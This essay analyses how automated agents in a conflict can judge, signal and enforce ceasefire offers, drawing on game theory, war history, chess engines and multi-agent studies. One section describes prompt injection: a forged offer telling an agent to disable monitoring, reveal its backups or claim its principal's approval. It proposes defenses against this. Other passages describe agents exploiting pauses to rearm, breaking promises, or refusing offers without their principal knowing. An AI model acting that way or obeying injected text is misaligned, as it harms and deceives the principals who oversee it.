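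The payoffs in the repeated game roughly indicate how large the step must be. Suppose that the first halt covers a fraction *s* of all targets, so that the payoffs in that period are *s* times those in the table, and that a full halt follows if the first one holds. An insincere B gives up 2*s* by holding fire in the first period, since it gets 3*s* instead of 5*s*. It can then attack during the full halt and gain 4, which is worth 0.8 now at a discount factor of 0.2. It will therefore keep the partial halt whenever *s* is below 0.4. If B spares a tenth of A's targets for one period, A can't tell whether B is sincere, because an insincere B with these payoffs would do the same.

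Kydd used his theory to explain the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, so the cuts were good evidence that the Soviet Union had no such plan.

### Osgood's plan for unilateral steps

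The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical procedure for building trust long before that. He set out the plan, known as GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side first announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. It announces each concession in advance, invites the other side to respond in kind without demanding a particular response, and carries out the concession on schedule. The steps have to be easy to check and small enough that the side making them can still defend itself. That side keeps going for a while even if the other does nothing. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps can be larger, and if it attacks, the response should be firm but no greater than the attack.

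An advance announcement combines the two ways of offering to stop, which are sending a message and pausing the attacks. An unexplained pause could have many causes, and a promise on its own is easy to make. If B announces that it will stop attacking A's storage servers at noon and then does so, A can tell that the pause was deliberate and that B did what it promised.

President Kennedy's policy in 1963 is the standard historical example of GRIT. In June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union responded with conciliatory steps, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The example is an imperfect test of GRIT because both governments had been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, and because the United States had completed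 a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and so gave up fairly little by stopping.

Laboratory experiments allow more control. Beginning in the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against what they believed was another person, but whose strategy the experimenters had fixed. The experimenters varied whether this other player declared a general wish to cooperate, whether it announced its cooperative moves in advance and whether it then made them. Volunteers generally cooperated more when the other player announced conciliatory moves and followed through than when it competed or made no such announcements.

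The experiments support Osgood's claim that announced concessions can draw out cooperation. They are weaker evidence about recognizing sincerity, because the stakes were small and neither player could use a pause to rebuild its forces. A volunteer who wrongly trusted the other player lost some points and could retaliate in the next round. Kydd's reasoning suggests that a more exposed opponent would learn very little from GRIT's opening steps and would have to judge sincerity mainly from the larger steps later in the series.

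### Limits that are easy to see

A concession can reassure an opponent only if the opponent notices it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why some limits are easier to recognize than others. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement and no way to communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices are focal points, options that stand out enough for each person to expect the other to choose them too.

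Schelling thought that enemies find limits in the same way. In the Second World War, both sides mostly avoided using poison gas on the battlefield without any agreement specific to that war. A rule of "no gas" is simple, whereas a rule allowing some gas would leave each side guessing how much, where and against whom. Rivers and round numbers can serve as limits too.

Simple limits are also easier to detect statistically. Suppose B attacks at random, ten times an hour on average. If B cuts its attacks to six an hour as a gesture, A may not notice, because an hour with six or fewer attacks would occur by chance about 13% of the time. An hour with no attacks would occur by chance about once in 22,000 hours. A complete halt is therefore much easier to notice than a 40% reduction, even if B limits the halt to one kind of target.

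Besides chance, another innocent explanation is that B crashed, but this is unlikely if its attacks stop exactly on the hour while its other work continues. B may also have stopped on purpose to prepare a better attack. No focal point can exclude this, since an insincere opponent can stop at noon as easily as a sincere one. Goldstein warned that programs may not share natural stopping places, so their designers would do better to agree on a few standard limits in advance.

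### When warring states talk to gain time

The probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10% above are invented, but history offers some guidance on what makes real offers more or less reliable. In *Words of War* (2025), Eric Min examined 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, recording day by day whether the two sides were negotiating and who was winning the battles. About a quarter of the 189 periods of talks he found led directly to the end of the fighting. That is close to the starting probability of 0.3 in the example, but it understates how often states were sincere, because sincere talks can fail. Russia and Poland, for instance, made a genuine attempt at peace in July 1919 without reaching agreement.

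Min calls talks sincere if the sides want an agreement and insincere if at least one side is using them for something else, such as gaining time or shifting blame by making an offer the enemy is sure to reject. In October 1962 China overran Indian outposts on a disputed border and then proposed terms. By Min's account, India spent weeks asking for technical clarifications before it resumed fighting with remobilized troops. Ukraine rejected a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022, fearing that Russia wanted time to conscript and resupply. Russian sources later confirmed that this was the plan.

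Talks can be insincere even when nobody is fooled. Sparta and Athens once agreed to a one-year truce that both meant to exploit. Sparta expected peace to weaken the Athenians' will to fight, while Athens wanted to strengthen its defenses. Sincerity can also change quickly. Thirteen months after their genuine attempt at peace, Russia and Poland met again in Minsk, and each made demands it expected the other to refuse, because both wanted to see who would win the battle for Warsaw.

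#### Who asked for the talks

States at war usually avoid talking. In Min's data, they negotiated on only 17% of the days. He argues that a major reason is the fear that an offer will look like weakness and encourage the enemy to fight harder. In December 1877, the Ottoman government lost Plevna, its last major stronghold on the road to Constantinople, to Russia. It then declared that the moment had come for both powers to accept peace, but five days later it sent out a second notice saying that it was not asking as a defeated state. An agent that expects a sincere sender to be frank about its position would have misread this offer.

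An unprompted offer to talk is informative because it risks making a side look weak, and a side with no interest in peace has less reason to take that risk. Outside pressure makes an offer less informative, because a government that gives in to mediators does not look weak, and one that refuses may look like the aggressor. Min therefore expected such pressure to produce more talks but less sincere ones.

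He used 1945 as a dividing line because the United Nations and other institutions that promote peace became much stronger afterward. States negotiated on 11% of war-days before 1945 and 28% after. The table compares talks the warring states arranged on their own with talks outsiders brought about.

| | Arranged by the warring states | Brought about by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of talks before 1945 | 77% | 23% |
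| Share of talks after 1945 | 33% | 67% |
| Likelihood that the war ends, compared with a day without talks | 11.8 times as high | 2.8 times as high |
| Battles during talks, compared with days without talks | 43% fewer | 6% fewer |

In the earlier example, outside pressure would raise the share of insincere opponents who send the message. If every opponent sent it, sincere or not, A's estimate would stay at 0.3. The operator of a computing platform could cause this by requiring every agent to propose a ceasefire before attacking. The rule would produce many offers, but recipients could not use them to judge whether a sender was sincere.

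Mediators' talks may fail more often because mediators choose the most hopeless wars. Min tested this with separate data on 151 outside attempts at peacemaking after 1945. Half of these attempts came in the first third of the war, and they were no more common in wars over more serious issues. This weakens that explanation, but the early timing suggests another. Early talks may fail because the two sides still disagree about who is winning, even if both would like a deal.

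#### What the battlefield adds

The other predictor is whether recent fighting has clearly favored one side. Min scored how lopsided the battles of the previous 60 days had been. Before 1945, each additional point made talks 15% more likely to begin and, once they had begun, 27% more likely to produce a settlement. After 1945, lopsided fighting no longer reliably predicted when talks would start, but each point more than doubled the likelihood that talks would produce a settlement. The data are consistent with anything from an 18% increase in that likelihood to a fourfold one.

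Min's explanation is close to Slantchev's idea that fighting ends once both sides have learned from it what to expect. A side that has been losing steadily has less hope that a pause will rescue it, and asking for one no longer reveals much. An offer made when neither side has a clear advantage deserves more suspicion, because the sender may still believe it can win after a rest.

A lull in fighting is a poor sign of sincerity by comparison. Battles were 30% less frequent during talks overall, but a side may fight less because it sincerely wants to stop or because it needs a break to regroup. Battles dropped more during talks that the states arranged themselves, which is some evidence of sincerity, though fighting continued during many of those talks too.

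Trusting an insincere offer can leave a side worse off. Min also compared the fighting in the 60 days before and after 143 periods of talks that failed to end the war. After the talks, the fighting shifted in favor of the side that had originally been attacked, which suggests that the pause had given it time to mobilize. The shift was strongest after the first failed talks in a war, and it disappeared when Min repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates instead of real talks. So a pause can change who is likely to win, as in the earlier example where A refuses to let B rebuild.

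The study's main weakness is that nobody can observe sincerity directly. In a UCLA Burkle Center talk on *Words of War*, Min acknowledged that his theory concerns intentions while his data cover only how talks turned out. Some failed talks he interprets as insincere may have been honest attempts. For an agent judging an offer, though, it is enough that unprompted offers and lopsided fighting tend to precede peace, even if they don't cause it.

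Tone is a less dependable sign of sincerity. Min studied the transcripts of the Korean War armistice talks in *Painful Words* (2022) and argued that negotiators become obstinate to show resolve when the fighting is fierce and its outcome unclear. Harsh language can therefore come from a side that wants a deal. A polite and detailed proposal can also be a stalling tactic. During those talks the Communist delegation nominated the Soviet Union, North Korea's main backer, as one of the neutral countries that would supervise the armistice. An agent that scored messages by how cooperative they sounded would reject some sincere offers and accept some insincere ones.

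### Forged offers

A program that receives a ceasefire offer over a network may not know who sent it, whereas diplomats usually know whose representative they are talking to. A third party that profits from the fight could forge an offer from B, then attack once A lowers its defenses. It could also keep the fight going by forging a rude refusal.

If offers can be forged, even a genuine one is weaker evidence that B is sincere. Suppose a third party would forge an offer from B half the time, whether or not B was sincere. A would then see an offer in 95% of cases in which B is sincere and 80% of cases in which it is not. The offer would raise A's estimate of the probability that B is sincere from 0.3 to only 0.34, instead of the 0.39 it would reach without forgery.

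Digital signatures solve most of this problem. B holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. B uses the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of the offer, and A uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone changes a word of the offer, the check fails. A needs to get B's public key from a source it trusts, preferably before the fight begins, because a forger could otherwise supply a false key along with the false offer.

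A valid signature shows only that someone with B's secret key signed the offer. It isn't evidence that B is sincere, and anyone who stole the key could produce one. An attacker could also record a genuine offer and resend it a month later, after B had changed its mind. To prevent this, each offer needs a unique number and an expiry time, and A has to reject numbers it has already seen.

B's agent may also lack the authority to make the offer. Its principal can show what authority the agent has by signing a certificate that names the agent's key and lists what the agent may agree to. A then checks the principal's signature on the certificate and the agent's signature on the offer. Signatures can't verify a pause in attacks, so A has to establish for itself that the attacks have stopped and that B was the one making them.

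### Reading an opponent's text without obeying it

An agent built on a language model receives both its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, so it may follow a command that its opponent wrote. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. A supposed ceasefire offer could tell the agent to switch off its monitoring, reveal where its backups are or ignore its earlier orders. It could also claim that the agent's principal has already approved the terms.

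The agent should treat everything in the message as evidence about the sender. A demand to stop at once, for example, is evidence that the sender wants the agent to stop. The agent should stop in response only if its own rules favor stopping on the available evidence. It should disregard any claim about its principal until it has checked the claim with the principal through a separate channel. A real order from the principal to stop is a different matter and should also arrive through that channel.

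Warning a language model about hostile text helps, but limiting what the model can do is safer. One program can check the signature and copy a few fixed fields from the offer, such as the start and end times. The language model can read any remaining text and report what it appears to mean, without access to weapons, passwords or the controls for starting and stopping attacks. A separate program, which never sees the opponent's free text, then applies the rules for accepting the offer. A deceptive message could still produce a misleading report, but it could not directly trigger an action.

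### A format for ceasefire offers

Fixed fields also make an offer easier to understand. In the hypothetical example below, two companies' agents have been deleting each other's jobs on a shared computing cluster. Most of the fields correspond to items that UN DPPA expects in a written ceasefire.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and principal | Agent B-7, for Company B | Shows who is making the promise |
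| Offer number | 4182, replying to none | Exposes repeated messages and links replies to offers |
| Scope | No deleting, pausing or altering Company A's jobs on the cluster | Defines what counts as an attack |
| Start | March 3, 14:00 UTC | Lets both sides stop together |
| End | March 4, 14:00 UTC, unless both renew | Prevents disagreement about when the promise lapses |
| Condition | Takes effect only if A accepts by 13:30 | Separates a proposal from a unilateral halt |
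| First step | B will spare A's storage jobs from 13:00 | Gives A something to check before it replies |
| Proof of authority | Company B's certificate and B-7's signature | Shows that B-7 may make this offer |

The scope field needs the most care. A list of prohibited operations is less elegant than a phrase like "no hostile acts", but both sides can compare the list with their logs. The phrase would be useless to programs like the Wikipedia bots, which undid each other's edits while doing ordinary maintenance. The start time should be conspicuous, such as the top of the hour, and the two agents need synchronized clocks.

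The format's optional first step applies Osgood's advice. B announces a small concession, and A can watch whether it happens. The concession is weak evidence of sincerity if B can resume deleting those jobs without losing anything. B could strengthen it by giving up its permission to delete them and letting the cluster's operator decide whether to restore that permission.

Offer numbers also help when messages cross. Baliga and Sjöström quote Schelling's example of two people who bargain by letter, each signing a binding commitment before the other's arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible positions, and no sale takes place. Two agents could make the same mistake by proposing different start times within the same second. If agents must cite an offer's number to accept it, neither can mistake the other's new proposal for agreement to its own. They also need a rule for choosing between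 offers that cross, such as adopting the earlier start time that both can still meet.

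## Deciding whether to accept

Suppose A has received a genuine offer from B and estimated how likely B is to keep it. Whether that probability is high enough for A to accept depends on how much A would gain if the pause held and how much it would lose if B attacked.

### The acceptance threshold

Let *q* be the probability that side B honors the pause. For A, let *F* be the value of fighting on, *H* the value of an honored pause, and *B* the value of holding fire while under attack. (The italic *B* stands for betrayal, not for side B.) If A accepts, it gets *H* with probability *q* and *B* with probability 1 − *q*, so it should accept when

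*qH* + (1 − *q*)*B* ≥ *F*, or equivalently *q* ≥ (*F* − *B*)/(*H* − *B*).

For one period of the repeated game, *F* (the value of fighting on) is 1, *H* is 3 and *B* is 0, so the threshold is 1/3. If a surprise attack also destroyed something A needed, *B* might be −2, and the threshold would rise to 0.6. The table applies both versions to A's three earlier estimates of B's sincerity, with *F* at 1 throughout.

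| A's evidence | *q* | Value of accepting if *B* = 0 | Value of accepting if *B* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer yet | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| A message that is easy to send | 0.39 | 1.17 | −0.05 |
| A costly signal | 0.79 | 2.37 | 1.95 |

An estimate of 0.3 is too low for A to accept in either version. The easy message raises the estimate just enough if betrayal would do little harm, and the costly signal raises it enough in both versions. A can also lower the threshold by making itself harder to hurt. If moving its backups out of reach before replying raised *B* to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and A's original estimate would be high enough.

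The rule leaves out the option of accepting and then attacking, which has the highest expected value within a single period. At *q* = 0.79, this option is worth 0.79 × 5 + 0.21 × 1 = 4.16, compared with 2.37 for accepting in good faith. An agent that picks the option with the highest expected value will accept offers it plans to break, unless its design or the agreement prevents this.

### Going back to war

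A threshold of 1/3 suits a pause that lasts one period and is followed by fighting whatever happens. If the pause could last longer, the threshold is lower. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless fighting is worth 10 to A and endless restraint is worth 30. If B attacks in the first period and A fights from then on, A gets 0 in that period and 1 in every later one, for a discounted total of 9. The threshold is then (10 − 9)/(30 − 9), or about 0.05.

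That low figure assumes that A can still fight after a betrayal. If the surprise attack crippled A so badly that it earned nothing afterward, the threshold would return to 1/3. A's ability to recover from an attack can therefore matter more to its decision than modestly better evidence about B.

In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) treat the ability to resume fighting as a central difference between war and trade. Someone who buys a bad used car without a warranty is stuck with it, but a party to an armed conflict can always go back to war if it regrets a deal.

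Some offers are too good to be credible, because the other side can go back to war too. In the prize contest, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30. If A offers B 60, A keeps only 40, which is less than it expects from fighting. Unless A has some other reason to stop, B should assume that A will break the deal.

Accepting an offer can also lower *q* through the ratchet effect, because it may reveal that the accepting side is weak. In one version of Fearon and Jin's model, a government can respond to a rebel group's acceptance by refusing to carry out the deal and going back to war. An agent should therefore estimate how likely its opponent is to honor the pause *after learning that the agent has accepted*. Accepting reveals less about an agent's condition if the agent also accepts pauses when it is doing well, not only when it is close to defeat.

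The model also gives a way to calculate the value of fighting on when a war has no fixed end. Let π be what the winner receives in each period after victory, *r* what a side receives in each period of fighting, α its chance of winning outright in a period, and β the chance that neither side wins. With complete information, a side should accept any lasting share per period of at least

[*r*(1 − δ) + δαπ]/(1 − δβ).

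Suppose π is 100, *r* is 10, δ is 0.9, and each side has a 5% chance of winning in any period. The formula gives about 29. Each side should settle for much less than half, even though it has an even chance of eventual victory. This is because the war would last ten periods on average, and fighting yields little in the meantime.

### Rewards that rule out a ceasefire

An agent's designers may determine whether it will ever accept a ceasefire when they choose its reward, long before any offer arrives. Suppose that a lasting halt in the prize contest would freeze both sides' current positions, leaving B with 35 of the 100 units. B still has a 0.4 chance of winning everything, and it would still lose 10 by fighting.

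| What B's reward counts | Fighting on | Halt | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for winning the whole prize, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Fight |
| Units won, ignoring the cost of fighting | 40 | 35 | Fight |
| Units won, minus the cost of fighting | 30 | 35 | Halt |

Only the last reward matches what B's principal cares about. Under the first, no evidence of A's sincerity could change B's decision, because even a perfectly honored halt is worth nothing. B would accept a temporary pause only if it improved B's chance of winning later. It would then accept pauses in order to rearm, which is the behavior its opponents should fear.

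Training on games can also leave an agent with little experience of stopping. *GameSmith* (2026) describes training language models by having them play zero-sum games against themselves. A draw gives both players 0, and if every action leads to the same result, the model has nothing to learn from the choice. The paper therefore treats a drift toward draws as a problem. In one small, fixed set of games, draws rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% during training, and the paper proposes using a much wider variety of games. This makes sense for zero-sum games, but a designer who wanted the model to handle ceasefires would need to add mixed-motive games.

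Giving an agent a bonus for every ceasefire could lead it to start fights in order to end them. In the repeated game, a period of mutual fighting lowers an agent's payoff by 2 compared with mutual restraint, so a bonus of 5 for each new ceasefire could more than make up for the loss. It is safer to reward the agent for what its principal keeps and subtract the losses from fighting, so that a ceasefire is valued for the damage it prevents.

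### Gambling when behind

An agent that gets the same reward for every defeat has a reason to take wild risks when it is losing. Political scientists call the same behavior in leaders "gambling for resurrection." A leader who will lose power after either a modest defeat or a catastrophic one has little to lose by fighting on.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models leaders who care only about staying in office and who depend on a group of supporters who care how the war turns out. For example, suppose that 200 people each support the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of the disputed prize, and that the leader needs a majority. With a settlement that gives the country 40%, the leader has less than a 1% chance of surviving. A gamble with equal chances of 30% and 50% gives the country the same share on average but raises the leader's chance to about 25%.

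A leader who is ahead has the opposite incentive. Settling at 60% makes survival almost certain, whereas gambling between 50% and 70% reduces the chance of survival to about three in four. The leader's attitude to risk comes entirely from the rule for keeping office. Goemans and Fey do not assume recklessness or pride, so the argument applies equally well to a program with a pass-or-fail reward.

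Their historical case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. They argue that Germany's leaders needed a better peace than they could get, so they launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain was unwilling to offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary.

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, looked for the same pattern across many wars. He compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which he describes elsewhere as containing several competing groups and excluding a large part of the population. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely both to lose power and to face exile, prison or death whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous. Wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer and killed more people on both sides. This comparison supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because mixed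 regimes may differ from others in ways that also prolong wars.

Making defeat less terrible for leaders should make them more willing to stop fighting. In the formal model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010), leaders concede more for peace when losing office is less punishing and depends less on the outcome. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric) makes the related argument that the threat of prosecution abroad causes leaders responsible for atrocities to cling to power when they might otherwise have fled into exile.

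Designers can discourage a losing automated agent from gambling by making its reward fall gradually as losses grow. If keeping 30 units scores 30 and keeping none scores 0, a losing agent still has something to protect. Designers should also check any pass mark that people apply separately from the reward. A company that replaces every agent finishing below 50% may select agents that gamble when they are at 40%, even if the training reward was sensible.

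### Draw offers and contempt

For decades, chess programs have had to decide whether to accept a draw. Under GNU's *Chess Engine Communication Protocol*, a standard for connecting engines to other software, an engine receives the message "draw" when its opponent offers a draw. It accepts by replying "offer draw" and declines by sending nothing. On an internet server, the opponent may have withdrawn the offer in the meantime, so the protocol requires the engine to keep playing until it learns that the game is over. An agent that accepts a ceasefire should likewise keep its defenses up until the other side confirms.

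Chess engines choose between a draw and playing on by comparing scores. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and an engine that plays on would win 40% of the time and lose the other 60%. Playing on is then worth −0.2, so a draw worth 0 is better. If the programmer lowers the value of a draw to −0.3, the engine plays on. Chess programmers call this adjustment "contempt" because it makes sense against an opponent presumed to be weaker.

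Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*, described a basic contempt setting for the chess engine Stockfish. A positive setting gave draws by repetition or by the fifty-move rule a negative score, so the engine avoided them, and a negative setting made the engine seek them. Lc0 (2023), the team behind the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero, introduced a version that accounts for the difference between the players' ratings. A separate setting controls the value of a draw. At 0 the engine uses normal chess scoring, while at −1 a draw is as bad as a loss, which suits a game that a player must win.

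Setting the value of a draw to −1, the same as a loss, rewards an engine only for winning. Milder contempt, which puts a draw above a loss but below 0, also has a counterpart in ceasefires, since a strong side may reasonably demand more before it stops fighting. But an agent that does this while overestimating its own strength will refuse good offers.

Such settings may also stop working when the rest of the program changes. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, reported removing Stockfish's contempt option after the developers tried hard but failed to make it work with the engine's newer neural evaluation. A designer who upgrades an agent should therefore retest whether it still accepts the ceasefires it should.

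Leela predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) does the same and points out that this distinguishes a likely draw from equal chances of winning and losing, whereas a single average score of 0 could mean either. An agent in a conflict also needs this distinction, because a certain stalemate and an even chance of total victory or total defeat may call for different replies to the same offer.

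### Calibrating resignation, and ceasefires

The way Go and chess programs learned when to resign offers a useful method for ceasefires, even though resignation is a form of surrender. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself and saved computing time by resigning those that were clearly lost. Resigning too early would lose winnable games without revealing the mistake, so DeepMind disabled resignation in 10% of the games. The program used these completed games to set its resignation threshold automatically, keeping the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

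Later programs used variations on this idea. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes training in which the program played 20% of its games to the end and resigned the rest once its expected score fell to 5% or less. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that in test matches between versions of the Go program KataGo, a game ended by resignation only when both sides had estimated the loser's chance of winning at below 5% for five turns in a row.

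Throughout training, Braun's chess program measures its mistakes by playing 20% of its games without resigning and recording when it would have resigned under a range of thresholds. It adopts a threshold only after at least 100 such cases, and only if, with 95% confidence, no more than 2.5% of the resignations would be wrong. The program can make the threshold stricter immediately but can relax it only in small steps. Even so, the measured error rate sometimes exceeded the target.

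To adapt this method to ceasefires, designers have to reverse the experiment. An agent that refuses a ceasefire cannot observe whether the other side would have honored it, just as a program that resigns cannot observe what would have happened if it had played on. The agent should therefore occasionally accept an offer it would normally refuse and record the result. It can do this freely in simulation, but in a real conflict it should do so only when the pause is short and a betrayal would do little harm.

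The error limit needs to change too. With payoffs of 1, 3 and 0, an agent loses 1 by wrongly accepting an offer and 2 by wrongly refusing one. If the agent insisted on 95% confidence before accepting, it would reject B's offer at *q* = 0.79, even though accepting is worth 2.37 and fighting on only 1. That limit would be right only if being attacked during the pause were worth −37. The acceptance threshold already accounts for both kinds of mistake, so calibration should mainly check that the agent's probabilities are accurate. About 39% of the offers it rates at 0.39 should be honored.

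This takes a lot of data. With 100 offers rated at 0.39, the standard error of the observed rate is about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between 0.39 and the threshold of 1/3. Few real conflicts will produce that many comparable offers, and simulated opponents may behave differently from real ones. The agent should also keep separate records for low-stakes and high-stakes pauses, because an opponent may honor unimportant pauses to set up a bigger betrayal, as in Kydd's model.

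### Authority to accept

Even an agent with good judgment may lack permission to stop. lichess-bot, a program that connects chess engines to the website Lichess, lets its operator give limited permission in advance. The operator decides whether the bot may resign and whether it may offer or accept draws based on the engine's evaluation. For draws, the operator also sets how close to even the evaluation must be, for how many moves it must stay there, and how few pieces must remain on the board. GNU's protocol also allows an operator to step in and agree to a draw by hand.

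A ceasefire agent could work under similar limits. Its principal could reasonably let it accept a pause on its own if the pause is short, covers only systems the agent controls, and requires no irreversible concessions. The principal should also set a maximum loss from betrayal, since an agent that underestimates this loss will use too low a threshold for accepting. In the earlier example of two companies deleting each other's jobs on a shared cluster, Company A might let its agent accept any halt of up to 24 hours as long as A's backups are intact, so the agent could accept B-7's offer without waking anyone.

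The principal should decide whether to accept a pause that has no end date, binds other agents, reveals secrets, or requires giving up access or destroying equipment. It should also make the decision when the agent's values for *F*, *H* and *B* depend on something the agent may not know, such as a planned upgrade or a negotiation between the two companies' lawyers. Surrender and settlement concern the dispute itself, so they should go to the principal unless it has explicitly delegated them.

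The fighting continues while the agent waits for permission. If agents act once a second and a manager takes an hour to answer, the delay lasts 3,600 periods, and in each of them both sides' payoffs are 2 lower than under mutual restraint. The offer may also expire. B-7's offer lapsed at 13:30, half an hour before the halt was due to start.

If the agent needs permission to accept, it should immediately confirm receipt of the offer, state that its principal has not yet decided, and say when it expects an answer. It can also propose a shorter pause within its own authority, such as ten minutes, and renew it while the principal considers the full offer. Until the principal decides, the agent should keep its defenses running and avoid irreversible steps. It should never claim approval it does not have, because if the principal later refuses, the opponent will see a broken promise and have less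 reason to trust its next promise.

An opponent could use a series of these short pauses to rearm, so the principal should limit how many the agent may accept. The principal should also decide in advance what the agent does if the principal doesn't reply. If silence always means refusal, the conflict can continue all night because a manager is asleep. For a low-risk pause that the other side is honoring, a better default is for the agent to renew up to the limit and keep trying to reach someone.

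Refusals also need supervision, because an agent that can refuse offers on its own can prolong a war without its principal knowing that peace was available. The agent should report every genuine offer it refuses, along with its estimate of *q* and the three values it used, so that the principal can correct them and reopen the talks.

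## Making a promise to stop credible

In the repeated game, B gains 2 by attacking while A holds fire, so B's promise to stop is not credible on its own. It becomes credible if B would lose more than it gains by breaking the promise, or if B can no longer break it.

### Deposits

B can hand over something valuable before the ceasefire starts and agree to forfeit it by attacking. If a violation gains *g* and comes to light with probability *p*, a deposit *D* deters B when

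*pD* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *D* ≥ *g*/*p*.

If a violation gains B 2 and is detected 80% of the time, the deposit must therefore be at least 2.5. B breaks even by attacking if the deposit is exactly 2.5, so A should ask for slightly more. If only 40% of violations were detected, the minimum would be 5. Such a deposit works even if A is sure that B is insincere.

Mistaken verdicts raise the required deposit slightly. Suppose an honest B has a 0.05 chance in each period of forfeiting its deposit for an attack it did not make. Attacking then raises B's chance of forfeiting from 0.05 to 0.8, a difference of 0.75, so the deposit has to be at least 2.67. An honest B expects to lose about 0.13 per period to mistaken verdicts, which is tolerable when peace is worth 2 more per period than fighting.

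Delay matters much more, because if B forfeits the deposit one period after the attack, the loss counts for only δ times as much, where δ is B's discount factor. For an impatient B with a discount factor of 0.2, the necessary deposit rises from 2.5 to 12.5, so whoever holds the deposit should be able to seize it at once. The holder should also wait before returning it, because an attack in the last minutes of a ceasefire may be discovered only after the ceasefire ends.

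Sometimes B cannot post a deposit large enough to deter it from a surprise attack. If the attack would gain B 25, the deposit would have to be more than 31. A would do better to secure its backups first, which would reduce the temptation.

Neither side should hold the other's deposit, because the holder could keep it. For two companies whose agents share a computing cluster, the cluster's operator is a natural choice, since it can log deletions and freeze computing credits. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes similar "compute bonds", which an agent forfeits by violating a contract, but leaves the detailed design to later work. The parties must also decide where a forfeited deposit goes. Paying it to A compensates A for the attack but gives A a reason to provoke or fake one. Destroying the deposit would not create that incentive.

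If the two sides don't trust any operator, they can use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that enforces an agreement automatically. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes smart contracts that hold funds in escrow and release them once preset conditions are met, which suits agents because nobody can sue them. This works well when a program can check the condition, for example by verifying a cryptographic proof that a computation is complete. But a smart contract can't detect whether B deleted A's jobs, so someone has to report it, and a dishonest reporter could cost either side its deposit.

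### Contracts that agents negotiate

Agents can also sign a contract that moves payoffs between them depending on what each does. Suppose an attacker must pay the other side 2.5, every attack comes to light, and the payments cancel if both attack. The repeated game's payoffs in each period then become

| | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A attacks | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

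Holding fire is now better whatever the other side does. An agent that holds fire gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the other side also holds fire, and 2.5 instead of 1 if the other side attacks. The contract therefore works even between agents that will never meet again.

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024) let agents learn to use such contracts by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract, which becomes binding if the others accept it. They proved that if the agents can observe everything relevant and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. Repeated interaction alone doesn't guarantee this, because two sides that both expect endless fighting have no reason to stop. An earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate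 Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), includes experiments with two, four and eight agents, in which contracts helped standard learning algorithms learn to cooperate.

The agent that proposes the contract can take most of the gain. B gets 1 per period from fighting, and the two sides together get 6 from peace, so A could propose a contract that gives B barely more than 1 and keep almost 5 for itself. The model also assumes that nobody can break a contract, so it shows what enforcement would be worth but not how to achieve it.

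Language models can use contracts without special training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games under different arrangements. In one, each model proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and they then decided whether to accept the winner. Another used a mediator, a trusted program that chooses moves for the players that delegate to it. In the repeated game, a mediator could hold fire for both sides if both delegated, and attack on behalf of a side that delegated alone. If A delegated, B would then get 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out.

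| Arrangement | Share of the gain from full cooperation that the models achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with records of past behavior | 23% or 32%, depending on the records |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users switch to the models that score best. When contracts, mediators or repeated play were in place, this selfish competition strengthened cooperation, and the share rose to at least 99%. They also cite the economists Jackson and Wilkie, who found that payments each side promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A contract should therefore take effect only after both sides accept it.

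The form of a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models cross a board where each square requires a colored chip, and many routes require chips that only the other player has. Players could make non-binding promises to supply chips for each other's later moves. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for one model to 94% for another, and some players may have failed because they had run out of chips.

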